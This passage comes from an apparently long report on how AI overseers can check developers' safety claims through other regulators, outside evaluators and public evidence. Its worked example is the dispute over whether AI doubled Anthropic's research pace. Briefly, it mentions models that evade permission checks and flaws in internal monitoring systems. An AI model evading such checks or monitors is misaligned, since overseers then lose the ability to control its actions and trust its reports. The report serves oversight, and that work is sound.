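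The European regulator, EASA, changed its approach and did its own review and test flights of the redesigned aircraft. It cleared the 737 MAX in January 2021, about two months after the FAA. It also reached some conclusions of its own, such as explicitly allowing pilots to silence a false stall warning that might distract them and temporarily barring autopilot use for certain high-precision landings. EASA's director said the agency would review American aircraft more independently in future.

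Other regulators had a good reason not to rely on the FAA's new tests. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots react when MCAS fails. Boeing was still affecting the results even after the FAA had started doing its own checks. A regulator that only accepted the FAA's figures would have had no way to notice this.

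### How the US and EU share drug-factory inspections

Regulators can also accept each other's work with more care. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and inspectors from EU countries used to visit many of the same drug factories. Since 1 November 2017, under an annex to a trade agreement, each side has been able to rely on the other's inspections of factories on its own territory. It works like this:

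1. Each side first assesses the other's inspectors. The FDA considered every EU country separately. It read the country's laws, conflict-of-interest rules, training records and a sample of its inspection reports, and it sat in on audits in which European officials examined a national inspectorate.
2. Once the FDA recognises a country's inspectorate, it can use that inspectorate's findings in place of a visit of its own. It can get the full inspection report, so it doesn't have to settle for a certificate that the factory passed.
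3. Each side keeps the right to inspect a factory on the other's territory if it sees a need.
4. Each side keeps monitoring the other's inspectorates and can suspend recognition of one whose standards slip. They also warn each other about serious quality problems.

The first step took years. The FDA needed a 2012 law to enter such an arrangement. It began observing European audits in 2014, recognised the first eight countries in November 2017, and recognised the last of the then 28 in July 2019. The agreement initially excluded some products, such as vaccines.

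This is acceptance, although each side has checked the other's inspectors beforehand. A factory that passes has still passed only one inspection, however many countries rely on it. The agreement also removed some independent evidence, because European importers no longer have to retest each batch of a covered American drug if the manufacturer has tested it in the United States. But inspectors now have more time for factories in countries where no regulator they trust does inspections. The trade-off is probably worthwhile, since a first inspection of a neglected factory is likely to reveal more than a second inspection of a well-run one.

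Officials mainly report how many duplicate inspections they have avoided. That figure doesn't show whether the inspections they rely on are accurate, and there seems to be no public study in which both regulators inspected the same random sample of factories and compared their verdicts. Such a study would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat and be a cheap way to learn how far a recognised inspection can be trusted.

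Regulators would find it harder to rely on each other's work for AI than for drugs. The drug inspectors on both sides work to similar rules about how to run a factory, but no equally detailed rules exist for testing a frontier model or judging a risk report, so one regulator can't easily tell what another's "pass" means. Sharing the work would also save less, because there are thousands of drug factories but only a few leading AI developers. Skilled testers are scarce, though, so regulators might reasonably accept each other's routine work and repeat only the tests that matter most.

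### Where governments stand on AI

Government AI institutes already run tests together, mostly to improve their methods. In November 2024 several of them formed an international network, and its American, British and Singaporean members published a first joint exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Later exercises covered more languages and AI agents. The institutes wanted to learn how small differences in procedure change a score, not to judge whether a model was safe, and the models they tested are now old. But the exercises are relevant to overseers, who need to know how much of the difference comes from the testers when two institutes get different scores.

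The American and British institutes have worked together more closely. In late 2024 they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests on the Claude model, and they then shared the findings. That counts as checking by both, although they depended on the same developer for access and had limited time. Governments can also interrupt such work, as the White House did in September 2026 when it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI.

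The law limits what regulators can share. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has an arrangement with them that guarantees adequate confidentiality. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. AISI's agreements with developers presumably also restrict what it can share.

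An overseer can get around part of this by doing what the DMV did and asking the developer for everything it gave another regulator. The developer is free to share its own secrets. But it could leave something out, so the overseer would want the other regulator to confirm at least the number and dates of the documents. Alternatively, both regulators could compute a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and compare them. Matching hashes would show that both have the same file without either regulator revealing its contents. If the hashes differ, the cause could be anything from a missing incident to a corrected typo, so someone would have to ask the developer or the other regulator what changed.

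### Britain's confirmation of the cryptographic findings

The most prominent recent confirmation concerns weaknesses that AI found in cryptography. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told journalists that the "discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not name the affected algorithms and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA.

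On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and had told the US government first. So the discovery is real, and the developers and the NSA had vouched for it without Britain's help. How much Britain's confirmation adds depends on what the NCSC did between hearing from the NSA and speaking to journalists.

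The NCSC could have checked the claimed flaw independently, because it is part of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, which employs many mathematicians. A flaw in a cipher is much easier to verify than most claims in a safety document. Experts can follow the mathematical argument step by step, or they can encrypt a message with a new key, perhaps in a weakened version of the cipher to save computing time, and see whether the attack recovers the key. If British experts did either, their confirmation is strong corroboration, because it doesn't depend on trusting the NSA or the companies.

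Whitehouse's reported remarks don't make clear whether they did. "Valid" suggests a check, but an official who fully trusted the NSA's analysis might well use the word without one. The prime minister's office said that Britain agreed with the NSA's assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). If Britain simply accepted the assessment, there were two announcements but only one government's analysis. The NCSC could have added a sentence saying whether its own staff had tested the weaknesses, and this would have revealed nothing about them.

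Readers could also easily mistake what Britain had confirmed. On 30 November Anthropic had published different research, about a theoretical quantum attack on the newer standards meant to replace today's encryption. Whitehouse said the two were "not in the same ballpark". But the News International story mentions an Anthropic method alongside the British statement, so a hurried reader could conclude that Britain had endorsed Anthropic's paper.

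The NSA and the NCSC agreed about the discovery but gave different advice on what to do. The NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the newer standards. The NCSC kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030. Both agencies said there was no immediate threat to the public, and they may have been addressing different audiences.

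### Questions for a counterpart

An overseer who hears that another regulator has confirmed something could put these questions to it:

- **Which claim are you confirming, in your own words?** As with an auditor's blank confirmation form, it is better not to supply the answer. If the DMV had asked NHTSA "What did the car do after it first stopped?", it would have learned more than by asking "Do you agree with Cruise's account?"
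- **What did you examine yourselves, and what did you take from the developer or another agency?** The NCSC's confirmation would be much more useful with an answer to this.
- **Who did the work?** The FAA's approval of the 737 MAX depended partly on people whom Boeing employed.
- **Who decided what you could see or test?** If the developer chose the files for both regulators, both may have the same gaps.
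- **Which version did you check, and when?** Boeing changed MCAS during development, and AI developers change models and safeguards more often than that.
- **What did the developer tell you, and on what date?** If the counterpart can't share the document, it may be able to say whether a particular incident or figure is in it.
- **What result would have made you refuse to confirm the claim?** A regulator that can't name one has probably not run a test.
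- **What couldn't you check, and what are you not allowed to tell us?** The second part matters because a counterpart that is bound by secrecy may otherwise appear to have no doubts.

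## How should an overseer weigh the channels when they disagree?

Another regulator's answers may contradict the developer's, and an outside evaluator or a court record may contradict both. An auditor who finds such a contradiction has to resolve it before relying on either source. Overseers of AI have no such rule and no agreed method for resolving contradictions. The procedure below combines evidence from auditing, other industries and AI developers' own record. It is not an established standard, and nobody has tested whether it helps overseers make better decisions.

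### Seven steps, in order

1. **Split the document into claims.** Write each one as a sentence that could turn out to be false, and note its type. "Our models are safe" has to become several sentences before anyone can check it.
2. **Set the stakes.** Ask which decision depends on the claim. A precaution is worth taking if the chance that the claim is false, multiplied by the harm the precaution would then prevent, is greater than its cost. If the harm is ten times the cost, a 10% chance is enough, and the overseer can stop checking once the chance is clearly above or below that.
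3. **Ask who could know the fact.** For many internal claims, only the developer's staff could. An independent organisation that had no way to observe the fact deserves little weight.
4. **Trace each source to its origin.** Follow every figure back to whoever measured it. Sources that lead back to the same measurement count as one, because if it is wrong they are all wrong.
5. **Check dates and model versions.** Two sources may disagree only because one describes July and the other October.
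6. **Look for contrary evidence.** Ask what traces a false claim would leave, such as a victim's logs or an employee's complaint, and look for them.
7. **State what remains on trust.** List whatever still depends on the developer's word alone.

An overseer should consider the stakes early because skilled checkers are scarce and most statements in a 200-page system card don't affect any decision the overseer has to make.

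### What the developer's word is worth

The weights in this table are for reassuring claims. Admissions usually deserve more.

| Type of claim | Weight of the developer's word alone | Best outside channel | Commonest trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Low when it says a model can't do something | Outside tests with safeguards off, on the released version | Treating a hurried test's failure to find an ability as proof that it is absent |
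| Safeguard | Low to moderate | Covert tests of the public product, and planted violations for internal monitors | Assuming that a filter that works in one place is on everywhere |
| Procedure | Moderate if a false statement carries a penalty, otherwise low | Original records, read by a regulator or a reviewer with access | Taking a reproduced score as proof that the developer followed the procedure |
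| Completeness | Very low | Several at once: victims, staff, and reviewers who can search the records themselves | Reading silence as confirmation |
| Internal | Low | Reviewers with access like an employee's, and whistleblowers | Counting several reports drawn from one company file as separate sources |
| Overall risk | Low as a verdict, though the argument may be worth reading | A review by someone who also has evidence of their own | Trusting the argument because its conclusion seems right |

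### Did AI double the pace of progress at Anthropic?

A real dispute makes the procedure easier to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. Second, it must be plausible that the cause is automated research rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

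In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) notes that the company had become less confident of this. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic expressed even less confidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

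On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. METR found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Using figures in the private version, it also calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The other document estimates the pace in October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have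 surprised them, and they did not all agree.

Most of the evidence that readers can see comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic had METR leave out some evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

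Cotra quotes yet another wording from Anthropic's share prospectus, that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it, judging from METR's public assessment and the text of the policy. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Three days after Cotra's post, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold.

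### Facts

The sources disagree less about the facts than their wording suggests. Anthropic's private estimate, METR's 1.97 and the 1.9 from the index are nearly the same. Given the confidence interval, the chance that progress on the benchmarks has really doubled is close to even. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

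The disagreement about the cause is more substantial. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training. But research also needs computing power for experiments, and Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more of it as AI made its researchers faster. Counting that increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also leaves open the possibility that hiring or growth in computing power for experiments sped up, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Readers can't check METR's 80% against these alternatives because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

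### Definition

Much of the dispute is about what the threshold means:

- **Twice as fast as what?** The policy compares progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR used the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which may include an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. If the fastest sustained rate was 20% above that average, 1.9 becomes about 1.6.
- **Progress in what?** The policy covers overall capabilities, while METR's figure covers well-specified tasks that are easy to grade. It is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work.
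- **How much of it must AI have caused?** If AI only has to be the main cause, METR's guess of 80% is enough. If AI has to double the pace without help from other factors, the total would have to reach 2.25 times the old rate with an 80% share, or three times with a 50% share.
- **Does an expectation count?** On Cotra's summary it does. A company that tells investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold is close to expecting it, although "may" leaves some room.

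Some of the most striking figures in the debate measure researchers' productivity, which the threshold doesn't measure. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the figure to argue that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR dispute that conclusion. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

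Cotra explains why productivity has to rise much more than progress does:

1. Capabilities depend on algorithms as well as on computing power for training. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.
2. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that number, or 4 to 9 times.
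3. The easy ideas run out sooner, so keeping up the new pace may now take about 10 times the labour.

If you run the first two steps backwards, doubling researchers' output would speed up overall progress by a factor of only 1.2 to 1.3. So even if Kwa is right, "more than double" doesn't show that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The index's figure of 1.9 doesn't have this problem, because it measures what the models can do.

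### Dates

Anthropic's August statement is about July, METR's main estimate is about October, and the prospectus is about the future. So "not yet" could have been right in July and wrong by October. Earlier estimates were also lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and about 1.7 from a card for a smaller model.

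Differences in dates can't fully explain the disagreement, however. METR thought an early crossing in July was plausible, and Anthropic still denied a crossing on 9 November, after METR had estimated a rate of about two for October.

An overseer should also check the date of the prospectus wording. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, discussed the full text on 28 October, but Cotra dates the statement to the first week of November. If Anthropic added the sentence in an amendment, something may have changed its view between the two versions.

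### How many sources are there?

A search for news about the dispute turns up at least a dozen pages, most of which trace back to Anthropic's own data. Some only report what the company published. Tom's Hardware repeats the code figures but notes that they are unaudited. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) and the OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026) both summarise the August risk report. The OECD page is an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, but a hurried reader could mistake it for the OECD's own finding.

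Two sources use data on models that anyone can test. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's own tests of public models.

| Underlying data | Sources that depend on it | What could make them all wrong |
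|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's scores for its internal models | The 1.9 estimate by METR, and through it Bot Mutiny, Cotra, Brinsa, Mowshowitz, Tadepalli and Davidson | Errors in the scores, or models tuned to the benchmarks |
| Anthropic's count of its code | Anthropic, Tom's Hardware, Kwa | Longer code that does no more |
| The public August risk report | Axios, Benzinga, OECD | Anything the public version left out |
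| Tests of public models | Epoch AI, Kinniment and colleagues | Stronger models that nobody outside the companies can test |

METR's assessment corroborates Anthropic's reasoning well but its data much more weakly, because METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores for internal models are the evidence against this, so it is a serious gap that no outsider has reproduced them. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

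METR's conclusion is a little more credible because it seems to have surprised METR's team, which Mowshowitz reports had not expected substantial acceleration. On the other hand, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety before METR reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had also turned down a job offer from Anthropic, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

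Anthropic has reasons both to say it has crossed the threshold and to say it hasn't. Crossing it would mean more work, but in Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the company's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, so investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the prospectus also warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The sentence about the threshold is better evidence than this general warning, but it still isn't a new measurement, because it comes from the same company and presumably the same data.

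### Deciding before the dispute is settled

The evidence strongly supports a large acceleration at Anthropic, but a doubling is about as likely as not. Cotra's reading is reasonable if METR's baseline is close to the one in the policy, but nobody has publicly shown that it is.

An overseer can act before resolving this. The measures in Anthropic's policy for this threshold, such as logs of critical development activity, are probably a small burden compared with the harm from a rapid acceleration that nobody is watching, so a chance of around 50% is more than enough to justify them. The overseer should also ask Anthropic which baseline and measure it uses, and what value would count as crossing the threshold. Without an answer, the two sides could have the same argument again over the next model.

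Three things remain on trust: the scores for internal models, METR's unpublished reasons for the 80% figure, and whether Anthropic gave METR everything relevant.

### Does discounting punish honest developers?

Developers could reasonably complain that an overseer who believes their bad news but discounts their good news gives them a reason not to look for problems. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its missing biological-weapon filters, and The Next Web called this the most serious thing in the August report. A competitor that had never looked for such problems would have avoided that coverage.

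An overseer can avoid much of this unfairness by accounting for how hard each company searched. Suppose an overseer expects about five serious incidents at each of two companies. The first has a search that finds 90% of incidents, and it reports three. The second has a search that finds 10%, and it reports none. If incidents happen independently, the first company has, on average, about half an incident left to discover, while the second has four or five. The company that reported more incidents is in better shape, and it can fix the three problems it found.

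Mowshowitz reasoned similarly about the August report. He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it described but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all, so he came away moderately positive. Journalists and investors may be less forgiving, so the objection still partly holds whatever the overseer does.

### Are outside checks too slow?

The dates support this objection. The August report covered models up to 15 July and came out on 14 August. METR published its review of the report's research section 83 days later. Anthropic had released newer models by then, and Fable 5.2 arrived four days after the review. METR's findings on OpenAI's internal monitoring, published on 22 October, describe the system as it was up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

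Reviews go out of date sooner when models improve faster. METR's November review came 16 weeks after the July cutoff. If models now improve twice as fast as they used to, that 16-week gap makes a review as out of date as a 32-week gap did before.

Some checks are faster, however. METR lists evaluations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 that it did before their release. Slow reviews are still useful for questions whose answers change slowly, such as whether a survey can support the conclusion a company draws from it. While a check is pending, an overseer can rely on the developer's word until a set date for decisions that are easy to reverse. The objection that checks are too slow is strongest for models used only inside a company, where there may be no release to delay and the model may already be helping to build its successor.

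### Do these demands favour large companies?

A small developer can't pay for nearly as much outside evaluation as Anthropic can. If buyers and regulators insist on corroboration, they may end up trusting only the companies that can afford it.

A single review takes fewer resources. METR's work on research speed at Anthropic took about half a year of one person's time, not counting Anthropic's staff time, and METR accepted no payment except free use of the models for its analysis. Skilled reviewers are scarcer than money, and they understandably choose to study the leading companies, so a small developer may be unable to get a review however much it offers to pay.

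An overseer can reduce this problem by demanding more evidence for claims that would do more harm if they were false. A small company whose model is far less capable than ones already in public use has few dangerous abilities to rule out. If anyone can download the model, outsiders can test it without the company's help. A pool that companies fund in proportion to their revenue could pay for the remaining testing. But if a small company's model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company should meet the same standard as a large one, because the harm would be the same.

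### When nobody can corroborate a claim

The overseer's options depend on its powers and on how bad a false claim would be.

The overseer's simplest option is to rely on the claim less. A government buyer that can't confirm how often a model evades permission checks can still use it to draft documents, but keep it away from systems where one evasion would be serious. An insurer can charge more or exclude the risk.

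An overseer can also approve a model for a limited time, such as three months, or only for certain uses, and require the developer to report any change that affects the claim. A buyer can write the claim into the contract, so that the developer has to pay if it proves false. This gives the developer a reason to check the claim before signing.

When the stakes are high and the evidence exists inside the company, an overseer with the power to require access should do so. Anthropic said it made the November redactions to avoid helping competitors, which is a fair reason not to publish the details but a weak one for withholding them from a regulator that has to keep them secret. METR's table of evidence it couldn't discuss would be a good list of what to ask for. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report.

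If the developer refuses, the overseer should ask why, since the material might belong to a customer or involve national security. A refusal without a good reason is some evidence against the claim. If a false claim could lead to irreversible harm, an overseer that controls approval should withhold it until someone can check the claim.
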